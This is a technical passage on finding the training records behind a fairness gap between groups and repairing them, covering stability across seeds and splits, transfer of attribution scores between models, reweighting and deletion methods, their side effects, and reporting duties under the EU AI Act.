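If the variance between splits is 4 and the variance between seeds is 16, the average result has a variance of 4.64 with 25 seeds on one split and 1.44 with five seeds on each of five splits. The second figure is somewhat too low because the formula treats the splits as independent, but they share records. For five splits that each use 80% of the data for training, a common correction makes the standard error of the average about 1.5 times as large as the formula for independent samples gives.

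Agreement in sign across runs is weak evidence when there are many records. If a record has no effect, its estimated effect will still have the same sign in ten independent runs about once in 512 times. If none of the 32,561 records in Adult had an effect, about 64 would pass this test by chance.

If two top-$k$ lists were random selections from the same $n$ records, they would share $k^2/n$ records on average. For top-100 lists from 10,000 records, that average is one, and four or more shared records would occur only about 2% of the time. When the training sets differ, the analyst should rank only the records that appear in both.

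This baseline is too easy to beat if the scores mostly reflect group and label. Suppose both lists consist entirely of high-earning men, and there are 1,000 such men among the 10,000 records. Random choices within that category would share ten records, so an overlap of ten says nothing about individuals. If lists 1 and 2 contain $k_c$ and $k'_c$ records from category $c$, which has $n_c$ members, the stricter baseline is

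$$\sum_c \frac{k_c\,k'_c}{n_c}.$$

If the lists share many more records than this baseline and removing those records also shrinks the gap on new splits, the analyst can report individual records. If the lists share no more than the baseline, but removing records that fit the same pattern keeps shrinking the gap more than removing matched controls does, the analyst can report the pattern but not individual records. If each split produces a different pattern, the analyst has only leads to investigate.

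Duplicate records can make a score jump between splits. Suppose the two bank branches' duplicate batches from the earlier example each have an independent 80% chance of being in the training set. When one batch is present, the other is also present in four splits out of five, so the first has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In the fifth split, it is the only copy and accounts for the whole gap. Before dismissing such a jump as instability, an analyst should search for near-copies of the record and test removing them all together.

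## Whether the findings carry over to a different model

A finding that holds across new seeds and splits may still be specific to one kind of model. This matters when people have to use scores from one model to draw conclusions about another. A lender may trace a gap in its logistic regression to the training data, then switch to boosted trees and keep the same data. An analyst without the compute to train a large network 100 times for TRAK may score the records with a smaller one. An outside auditor may have the training data but no access to the model, and so have to score the records with a different one.

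### Why the same records can matter to one model and not another

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning algorithm as the whole function that turns a training set into a model, including the architecture, the optimisation method and every other design choice. A record's leave-one-out effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data, so the same record can have different scores for two models, and both scores can be right.

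The fifteen-record example shows that a small change to the model can change the findings. Group A has 6 positives among 10 records and group B has 1 among 5. Suppose a second model adds a penalty of $\frac{5}{2}(\theta_A^2+\theta_B^2)$ to the summed loss, which pulls both predicted rates towards zero. Each group's rate is then its number of positives divided by five more than its number of records. This gives rates of 0.40 and 0.10, a gap of 0.30.

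| Record removed | Change in the gap, no penalty | Change in the gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, group B | −0.050 | −0.011 |
| Positive, group A | −0.044 | −0.043 |
| Negative, group A | +0.067 | +0.029 |
| Positive, group B | +0.200 | +0.100 |

B's negative records contribute most to the gap without the penalty, but A's positive records contribute most with it, by a factor of four. Deleting three of B's negative records cuts the gap from 0.40 to 0.10 in the model without the penalty, but only from 0.30 to 0.26 in the model with it. Deleting three of A's positive records would have halved the gap in the model with the penalty. Real software can differ in similar ways. For German Credit, the top patterns depended on whether sklearn or PyTorch fitted the logistic regression.

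If the gap arose because the old model was too simple to fit one group's pattern, a more flexible model may not have it, leaving nothing for the old scores to explain. The analyst should therefore measure the new model's gap before asking whether the old findings apply to it.

### Smaller versions of the same network

The most encouraging results come from stand-ins that differ from the target only in size. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the width of every layer multiplied by a constant. They computed TRAK scores from eight models at each width, then tested how well those scores predicted the outputs of the widest model after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 when the TRAK scores came from the widest model and never fell below 0.19,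 even for stand-ins about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for stand-ins more than 1,000 times smaller.

The stand-ins' scores were nearly as accurate as the large model's own, but even those were poor at predicting how the large model would respond to a change in its data. Their rank correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the limits of current estimators and the randomness of retraining, and they accept that better estimators might be more sensitive to model size. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee that two models will identify the same training images as influential. Two sets of predictions with correlations of 0.21 and 0.19 with the same results can have almost any correlation with each other, from about −0.92 to 1. The most helpful and most harmful images for a given test image largely overlapped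 across model sizes, which is better evidence of agreement, although this was a visual comparison of examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues found clearer failures with language models. They trained models of several sizes on ten different collections of text and checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters. A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 1/175 of the compute, generally tracked the large one well. A model with 40 million parameters, trained with 1/370 of the compute, tracked it poorly on two of the six test sets, the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Some small models tracked the large one even on tasks where they did no better than guessing, so low accuracy does not explain the poor match.

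These comparisons used whole collections of text. When the researchers instead used small models to choose individual training texts for the large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. That reduction is much smaller than the thousandfold one on ImageNet, though the two experiments measured different things.

A stand-in's training settings can matter as much as its size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters on a web-text collection and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original collection came out ahead at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and behind at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal with a single step of size $\eta$, which changes the held-out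 loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}^\top \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^\top H_{\text{val}} \nabla \ell.$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on the training data, and $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ and $H_{\text{val}}$ are the gradient and Hessian of the held-out loss. The first term measures how well the two gradients agree, and the second measures curvature. Suppose dataset A has an agreement of 1.0 and a curvature of 20, and dataset B has 0.8 and 10. At $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the held-out loss more (0.0090 against 0.0075), but at $\eta = 0.05$, B lowers it more (0.0275 against 0.0250).

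Their remedy is to train the stand-in with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 ways of selecting and cleaning text, this raised the rank correlation between the stand-in and a billion-parameter model above 0.95, even though they tuned the large model separately for each dataset. They ranked whole datasets by their effect on loss, so the result may not hold for single records or for effects on a gap.

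### Different kinds of network

Attribution scores carry over less well to a model with a different architecture than to one of a different size. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used as their target a ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, trained on 5,000 images to tell cats from dogs. They computed TRAK scores with various stand-in models and compared the resulting predictions with the target's outputs after retraining it on each of 50 random subsets of the data.

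| Stand-in | Parameters, relative to the target | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same as the target | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |

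Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stand-in from the same family works and a mismatched one does not. But ResNet-18, which shares the ResNet name and has about as many parameters as the deeper ResNet-9, did worse than a plain convolutional network. They attribute this to the deeper ResNet-9's layout being closer to the target's. An auditor who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could have chosen one of the worst stand-ins in the table.

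TinyResNet lost about a third of the score with 1.5% of the parameters, while the smallest ImageNet stand-ins lost a tenth with far fewer. One likely reason is that TinyResNet leaves out a whole stage of the network, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues changed only the width and used a scheme that kept the training settings suitable at every width. A larger stand-in is not necessarily better. For a six-layer music-generating model, a three-layer stand-in scored 0.448, close to the model's own 0.458, but a nine-layer one scored 0.287.

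TRAK scores from untrained networks with random weights also predicted the effects of data changes better than chance, and averaging over more of these networks improved the predictions. With GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scores computed before fine-tuning reached 0.182, compared with 0.161 afterwards. A separate run in the same paper gave 0.169 for the fine-tuned model, so the difference is probably too small to matter.

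This saves computation, but it makes a positive score weaker evidence. A network with random weights has learnt nothing from the data, so its scores can reflect only the labels and which records that architecture treats as similar. A pre-trained model's scores can also reflect what it learnt elsewhere. An analyst who gets a score of 0.18 for a trained classifier therefore can't assume that the attribution has captured what the classifier learnt from these records.

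### Finding where two models use the data differently

ModelDiff, the method Shah and colleagues developed, looks for such differences directly. It compares datamodels, whose weights refer to training records and not to a network's internal parts, so it can compare a neural network even with a decision tree. It works as follows:

1. For each test case, fit a datamodel under each algorithm, and scale both sets of weights to length 1. Call them $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$.
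2. Subtract the part of the first that the second shares:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \left(\theta^{(1)\top}\theta^{(2)}\right)\theta^{(2)}.$$

3. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most across test cases, using principal component analysis.
4. Look at the test cases that lie furthest along each direction, and guess what they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other test cases, and measure how much each algorithm's predictions change.

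For example, if three training records have weights of (0.8, 0.6, 0) under one algorithm and (0.8, 0, 0.6) under the other, the remainder is about (0.29, 0.60, −0.38). The second record has the largest value because only the first algorithm relies on it.

Shah and colleagues applied ModelDiff to Waterbirds, comparing networks trained from scratch with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. One direction picked out yellow land birds. Adding a small yellow square to a photograph raised the from-scratch models' confidence in "land bird" by 12 percentage points and lowered the pre-trained models' by 4. Another direction picked out photographs with human faces in the background. Adding a face raised the pre-trained models' confidence by up to 4 points and hardly affected the from-scratch models. Pre-training therefore removed one misleading cue and added another. Deleting photographs of yellow land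 birds might help the from-scratch models, but there is little reason to expect it to help the pre-trained ones.

These two kinds of model had very different accuracies, 63.9% and 89.1%, so their use of different cues is unsurprising. But ModelDiff found similar directions when it kept only test cases where both algorithms gave the same prediction. An analyst therefore can't conclude from matching predictions that two models depend on the same records.

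### What the evidence implies for gaps between groups

Most of this evidence concerns how training records affect the loss or output for ordinary test cases, which may carry over to another model more easily than how they affect a gap between groups. A record that raises accuracy equally for men and women does not change the gap. Records could therefore have similar overall effects in two models, while the much smaller effects that remain after subtracting one group from the other differ.

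In *CS-Shapley*, Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022) tested whether data values computed with one classifier carry over to another, though they measured accuracy rather than bias. They valued the records in nine datasets with each of four classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and gradient boosting. They then removed records from most to least valuable, retraining a different classifier as they did so. The retrained classifiers included a small neural network, because valuing one dataset with it directly would have taken nearly four months. Accuracy fell in much the same pattern whichever classifier they retrained, and logistic regression was a particularly good source of values.

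That seems to contradict the table above, in which logistic regression was almost useless for attributing a ResNet's predictions, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Schoch and colleagues removed the most useful records and measured overall accuracy, so the values only had to identify records that help most models. Zhang and colleagues required the scores to predict small changes in the output for each test image. The difficulty of tracing a gap is probably between the two, since a gap averages over many people but depends on small differences.

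The choice of scoring model also matters less when the purpose is to find wrong labels, because a label is right or wrong whatever the model. *OpenDataVal* (2023) found that valuation methods compared broadly the same way with different prediction models, but *LossVal* (2024) reports that Data-OOB, which scores a record by how well models trained without it predict its label, worked worse with a neural network than with logistic regression. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values don't change with the prediction model, because they use only a nearest-neighbour model. This is convenient, but the same score can't accurately estimate a record's effect on every model.

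Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver take the opposite view, that the value of data should not depend on the learning algorithm. Their FairShap experiments come closest to testing whether reductions in gaps carry over between models, because scores from a nearest-neighbour rule reduced the gaps of boosted trees. On Adult, however, uniform weights within each group and label worked about as well. The experiments are therefore good evidence that changing the balance of groups and labels carries over between kinds of model, but weaker evidence that scores for individual people do.

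The evidence on whether readable patterns carry over to a different model is mixed. On the Adult dataset, Gopher's top pattern for a neural network nearly matched FUME's for a random forest. On German Credit, Gopher's top pattern for logistic regression had nothing in common with FUME's for a random forest. Both the model and the search method differed, so either could explain the disagreement.

An analyst can run the missing test by removing records that one model flagged, retraining another, and comparing the result with matched controls. Suppose the records came from a logistic regression, the new model is a set of boosted trees, and every deletion has the same mix of groups and labels:

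| 400 records removed before training the boosted trees (invented figures) | Gap on the confirmation set |
|---|---|
| None | 0.170 |
| Random, same groups and labels | 0.150 |
| Flagged by the logistic regression | 0.144 |
| Flagged by the boosted trees' own scores | 0.135 |

The logistic regression's list achieves 0.026 of a possible 0.035 reduction in the gap (74%) when measured from the original gap, and 0.006 of 0.015 (40%) when measured from the control. The 40% figure is the better estimate of how well the choice of individual records carries over.

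### Auditing a model without having it

An outside auditor's options depend on what the developer discloses. If the auditor can submit cases and see the predictions, measuring the gap is straightforward, but tracing it to training data is harder. Distillation, which trains a stand-in model on the target's outputs as well as the recorded labels, might help. Zhang and colleagues found that it brought the stand-ins' outputs closer to the target's but hardly improved attribution. The attribution score rose from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18 and fell from 0.137 to 0.118 for the plain convolutional network. Knowing the architecture in some detail helped far more than being able to query the model.

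The papers assume throughout that the auditor has the training data, and cite disclosure rules such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary might reveal a suspicious source, but nobody can train a substitute model on it.

A stand-in model could get a good linear datamodeling score and still give the wrong explanation for the classifier a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. Zhang and colleagues object that the score tests predictions about newly trained models with the target's design, not about one particular trained model. The bank's classifier came from a single training run, and some of its gap may be due to that run's seed or record order.

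Models of similar accuracy can produce different rankings, so an auditor should recompute any scores supplied by a party with an interest in the result.

An auditor who doesn't know the model's architecture can train substitute models of several kinds and keep only the patterns that recur in all of them. The auditor can then ask the developer to retrain the real model on the full data, without the records that fit those patterns, and without a matched control set, using the same ten seeds each time. That takes 30 training runs, and the developer has to disclose only the gaps and rates for each group, not the model.

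## Removing, reweighting, relabelling or collecting data

After a finding has held up on new people, new seeds and other models, the analyst still has to choose a repair. Attribution scores alone are not enough to make that choice, because they estimate how the gap would change if certain records changed, and the right repair depends on what, if anything, is wrong with those records.

| What the investigation found | Repair to try | Main risk |
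|---|---|---|
| Labels that another source shows to be wrong | Relabel | Correcting errors in one direction only |
| Too few records from one group | Collect more | New records repeat the old process's faults |
| Accurate labels, but a correlation that will not hold in use | Reweight, or remove the excess records | Moving the errors to another group |
| Duplicates, corrupted rows or people from the wrong population | Remove | Losing scarce records |
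| An accurate record of a real inequality | Often none to the data | Hiding the inequality instead of reducing it |

Relabelling keeps the rest of each record, so it is the best repair for a label that someone has shown to be wrong. But it can introduce a new bias if the analyst checks only the labels that attribution ranks highest. For an income gap that favours men, these tend to be women's low-income labels, so the analyst would correct only the women wrongly labelled as low-income. If the survey's errors were equally common in every group, the corrected data would then be biased in favour of women. Checking a random sample from every combination of group and label shows whether the errors favour one group. The held-out labels need the same corrections, or the repaired model will look less accurate than it is.

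Collecting more records helps when the worse-served group's learning curve is still falling, but it can be expensive. If the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks with the square root of the number of records, halving it takes four times as many. Choosing carefully whom to add can get more out of a small budget. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted a decision tree to influence scores and used it to choose 100 unlabelled retina images for labelling, ten at a time. The resulting detector of diabetic eye disease was more accurate than detectors trained on images chosen by five other methods. They chose images to improve accuracy, so an analyst tracing a bias would instead use influence on the gap between groups.

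Data are hardest to repair when they accurately record a real inequality. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a screening model trained on data altered to hide this would miss cancers in women. On the Adult dataset, even a perfect classifier would have a statistical parity gap of about 0.20. A model with a gap of 0.01 must misclassify at least 6% of people, and it can keep errors that low only by making favourable predictions for low-earning women. Such errors may be acceptable if the model decides who sees a job advertisement, but not if it estimates who needs income support. If an employer wants to use past pay to set new salaries, it is better to change what the model predicts than to change the data.

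### One weight for each group and label

The simplest form of reweighting gives the same weight to every record with the same group $a$ and label $y$. Kamiran and Calders proposed the usual formula:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{\Pr(a)\,\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a,y)} = \frac{\Pr(y)}{\Pr(y \mid a)}.$$

In the weighted data, the label is independent of the group, while each group and each label keeps its original share of the total weight. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the side effects on simulated data, repeating each setting 3,000 times with 10,000 people. In one setting, a fifth of the people belonged to group A, and the condition that the model was meant to detect was present in 13.5% of group A and 10% of group B.

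The overall rate is then 10.7%, so A's positive records get a weight of $0.107/0.135 \approx 0.79$ and its negative records get 1.03. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, these weights multiply the predicted odds for A by about 0.77. A predicted probability of 55% drops to 48%, below the usual threshold. The odds for B rise by only 8%, because B is the larger group and its rate is already close to the overall rate.

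Ionescu and colleagues found that weighting halved the statistical parity gap, from 4.1 to 2.1 points. But it also raised the share of cases the model missed in group A from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more people per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and about three quarters of that reduction came from the rise in A's miss rate. When the group with the higher rate of cases was the majority, the rise in its miss rate accounted for only 15% of the reduction. When that group was the minority, weighting raised its miss rate with all six kinds of classifier. Overall accuracy always changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, the gap in miss rates was almost zero before weighting and 4.3 points after it.

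Those simulations used correct labels, and wrong labels can reverse the conclusion. In postpartum depression, for example, if clinicians screen women from ethnic minorities less often, the records undercount their cases, and a group with a high true rate can appear to have a low one. Weighting then raises the group's predicted risk, which partly corrects for the undercount. The analyst can't tell from the training table whether a group's low recorded rate is real or a result of less screening.

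### Repairs guided by influence

Influence scores let practitioners treat each record differently. The simplest method is to delete the records that most widen the gap. Chhabra and colleagues deleted up to 5% of the training data for logistic regressions on four datasets, including Adult and CelebA. This substantially reduced the statistical parity gap. Random deletion had little effect, though it is a weak control.

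Their experiment with a changing population is closer to practical use. They trained income classifiers on 18,000 Californians from 2014 and tested them on Californians from 2018 and on people in Michigan from both years. Deleting 600 records made an ordinary logistic regression competitive with methods designed for fairness. The scores came from validation records that resembled the new population, so an analyst would need some labelled data from wherever the model will be used.

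Chhabra and colleagues also deleted records from data that an attacker had altered to make a model unfair. On German Credit, deletion cut the gap from 0.268 to 0.005 under one attack and to 0.000 under another, with 65.0% accuracy both times. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction could also produce these figures.

Reweighting can keep more of the data than deletion does. In *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, Li and Liu (2022) compute a weight for each record under constraints on both fairness and predictive performance. They report closing equal opportunity gaps on tabular data without lowering performance. In later tests, *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2024) found that Li and Liu's method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on COMPAS, 1.0 on Adult and 3.5 on German Credit. The equal opportunity gap shrank on the first two datasets but rose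 from 0.041 to 0.107 on German Credit. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a neural network on Adult, where a version of the method cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.113 to 0.021 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Both papers propose rival methods, but their results suggest that whether reweighting can improve fairness without lowering performance depends on the dataset.

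FairIF needs to know people's groups only in the validation set. Let $d_P$ and $d_N$ be the current gaps in true positive and true negative rates, and let $b_{P,i}$ and $b_{N,i}$ be the estimated changes in those gaps per unit of extra weight on record $i$. The method finds the weight changes $\epsilon_i$ that minimise

$$\Big(d_P + \sum_i b_{P,i}\,\epsilon_i\Big)^2 + \Big(d_N + \sum_i b_{N,i}\,\epsilon_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert,$$

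then retrains with a weight of $1/n + \epsilon_i$ on each record. The last term keeps the changes small, because influence estimates are unreliable for large ones.

On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, this cut the average of the two gaps from 0.072 to 0.005 with almost no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS it only cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.220 to 0.218. The CelebA results contain an error. Wang, Wu and He list an equal opportunity gap of 0.315 and an average gap of 0.122, but the average must be at least 0.157, which is half of the equal opportunity gap.

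IFFair chooses how much weight to take away from each record. Let $\Delta_i$ be the estimated change in the disadvantaged group's total loss when record $i$ is absent, minus the change in the other group's total loss. Let $U_i$ be the change in the overall loss. The method finds cuts $c_i$ between 0 and 1 that minimise $\sum_i c_i$ subject to

$$\sum_i \Delta_i c_i \le \lambda_f \sum_{\Delta_i<0}\Delta_i, \qquad \sum_i U_i c_i \le \lambda_u \sum_{U_i<0}U_i,$$

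and gives each record a weight of $1-c_i$. Setting $\lambda_f$ to 0.5 demands half of the largest possible estimated improvement. If three records have $\Delta$ values of −4, −3 and −1, the cheapest way to get half of the total is to remove the first completely, provided the second constraint allows it.

Using total losses is a weakness when groups differ in size. The Adult dataset has about twice as many men as women. If removing a useful record raised everyone's loss equally, men's total loss would rise about twice as much as women's, and the method would treat the removal as an improvement in fairness. The constraint on overall loss limits this problem, but averaging within each group would avoid it.

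Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, skip retraining and edit the finished model's parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{fair}} = \hat\theta + s\sum_{k \in T} H^{-1}g_k.$$

Here $T$ contains the records that most widen the gap according to their influence scores, and $s$ sets the size of the edit. The method adds records to $T$ until the gap on the validation set stops shrinking. With 500 records in $T$, about 2% of the Adult training data, the statistical parity gap on new people fell from 0.18 to 0.01. It fell from 0.22 to 0.01 on a health-insurance task and from 0.17 to 0.03 on toxic-comment detection.

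These are large reductions for very little computing, but they don't show what deleting the 500 records would do. The method's approximation of the Hessian has the wrong scale, so Sattigeri and colleagues try several values of $s$ and keep the one with the smallest validation gap. The edit therefore takes its direction from the influence scores, but its size from this search. For the comment task, one version built on BERT, a language model from 2018, reduced the gap from 0.246 to 0.011. Its balanced accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.1%, where guessing would score 50%, so the model was poor before and after the edit. Editing the model also leaves the training data unchanged, so the gap may return when someone retrains the model.

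### Whether attribution is worth the extra work

Yang and colleagues compared IFFair with weights based only on group and label, using a neural network on seven datasets. Each gap below is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Dataset | Gap: no repair | Group and label | IFFair | Accuracy: no repair | Group and label | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.142 | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% |
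| COMPAS | 0.282 | 0.076 | 0.118 | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| German Credit | 0.196 | 0.428 | 0.052 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Law students | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Medical survey | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.067 | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Bank marketing | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| Crime in communities | 0.369 | 0.224 | 0.277 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% |

IFFair had the smaller gap in 17 of 28 comparisons across all four fairness metrics. Its advantage in accuracy is clearer, but the comparison exaggerates it. The simple weights give every combination of group and label the same total weight, which also makes favourable and unfavourable labels equally common. Only about 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, so a model trained on evenly balanced labels predicts too many high incomes and loses accuracy for that reason alone. Kamiran and Calders' formula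 keeps the original share of each label and would have been a fairer baseline. On Adult, FairShap's individual weights did no better than giving the same weight to everyone with the same group and label.

Influence-based weights may also largely reproduce the effect of simply balancing group sizes. When Wang, Wu and He inspected the CelebA photographs whose weights changed most, they found that FairIF had given more weight to blond men and less to blond women. The same adjustment could have been made from a count of each group. FairIF's practical advantage is that it does not need sex labels for the training photographs.

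A method that needs much less computation may offer the same advantage for images. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image and checks whether the trained model's prediction changes. The idea is that a model classifies typical images by a broad rule, such as "water means water bird", and memorises the exceptions from fine details that blurring destroys. The check takes two forward passes (ordinary predictions) per image. Kumar then splits each class by whether the prediction changed, and retrains with equal total weight on the two groups.

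On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images with an unusual background and 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups to balance the data. Auto-D3M, which also needs no group labels, reached 81.0% but relied on many trained models. Only 169 of the 462 images that Kumar's method flagged had an unusual background, so the list is good enough for reweighting but not for deciding which images are at fault. The experiment used one dataset, one seed and one amount of blur, and blurring has no obvious equivalent for a table of incomes.

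Methods that reduce bias on Waterbirds may not do so on data about people. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately. It measured bias with an equalized odds score, where 100 means no gap between groups. On Waterbirds, resampling the training data raised the score from 66.5 to 90.9, retraining the last layer raised it to 97.8, and both improved accuracy. On a CelebA task with gender as the protected attribute, neither method changed the original score of 81.9 by more than 0.2. On FairFace, resampling and last-layer retraining lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 3.6 points respectively.

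Tan and colleagues suggest that a misleading background is easier to correct than the subtler differences between social groups. They also found that few repairs reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen optimiser and learning rate, so an analyst should tune the original model before crediting a repair with any improvement. FIS, the only method in the benchmark that uses influence, worsened performance for both groups on six of the seven test sets. It was designed to choose which new examples to label, so it may not suit fully labelled training sets.

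The most dependable method was RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations to the training images and was not designed for fairness. It improved performance for both groups on all seven test sets, but the performance gap between the groups widened slightly on five of them.

### Side effects

A repair can make a group worse off even when it shrinks the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues therefore check whether any group's error is higher than under well-tuned ordinary training. The result can change on new data. Last-layer retraining improved performance for both groups on the validation sets of all seven datasets, but on the test sets of only two. An analyst should therefore run this check on the confirmation set, after choosing the repair.

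Improving one metric can worsen another. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS, weighting by group and label reduced the statistical parity gap from 0.160 to 0.037 but increased the difference in error rates between groups from 0.019 to 0.059.

Some intersections of groups can be worse off even when there is no gap by sex or race alone. Suppose white men, white women, Black men and Black women are equally numerous, and a repaired model gives favourable predictions to 30%, 10%, 10% and 30% of them, respectively. The rate is 20% for men, women, white people and Black people, so both gaps are zero. But white women and Black men receive favourable predictions a third as often as the other two groups.

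Deletion also removes records from groups that already have few. In the law-school data that Bhatt and colleagues studied, 80% of the records that a fairness ranking marked for deletion were women's. Reweighting keeps the records but can make the model depend heavily on a few of them. To give the four Waterbirds groups equal weight, a program must draw each of the 56 images of water birds on land about 62 times as often as an image of a land bird on land. By a standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, the 4,795 weighted images are equivalent to about 650 equally weighted ones. Caton and Haas (2020) warn in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that reweighting can make classifiers unstable, so the repaired model needs testing over several seeds. They also warn that weights make the process less transparent, because they change the composition of the data without changing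 any visible value.

### What to put in the report

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article doesn't require training-data attribution, but a diagnosis could form part of a provider's evidence of compliance.

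A clear finding might read: "Removing these 400 records cut the gap from 0.190 to 0.150. Removing random records with the same groups and labels cut it to 0.165. We checked 50 of the 400 against tax records and found two wrong labels." A reader can see from this that the records affect the gap and that wrong labels are probably not the main reason. The full report should contain:

1. The metric and the groups, with each group's size, true rate of favourable outcomes and error rates, and an interval for the gap.
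2. The source and version of the data, and any change in the groups' shares at each step of the pipeline.
3. The attribution method, its settings and sign convention, the number of seeds and splits, and how many patterns the search examined.
4. The records or pattern found, with examples that a reader can look up, and how consistently they reappeared across runs.
5. The change in the gap on the confirmation set, beside the change from removing matched controls.
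6. Evidence from outside the training data about whether the records are wrong, and who checked them.
7. The repair chosen and the simpler ones tried, with every group's rates before and after, including intersections large enough to measure.
8. How much of the gap remains unexplained, and when someone will measure it again.
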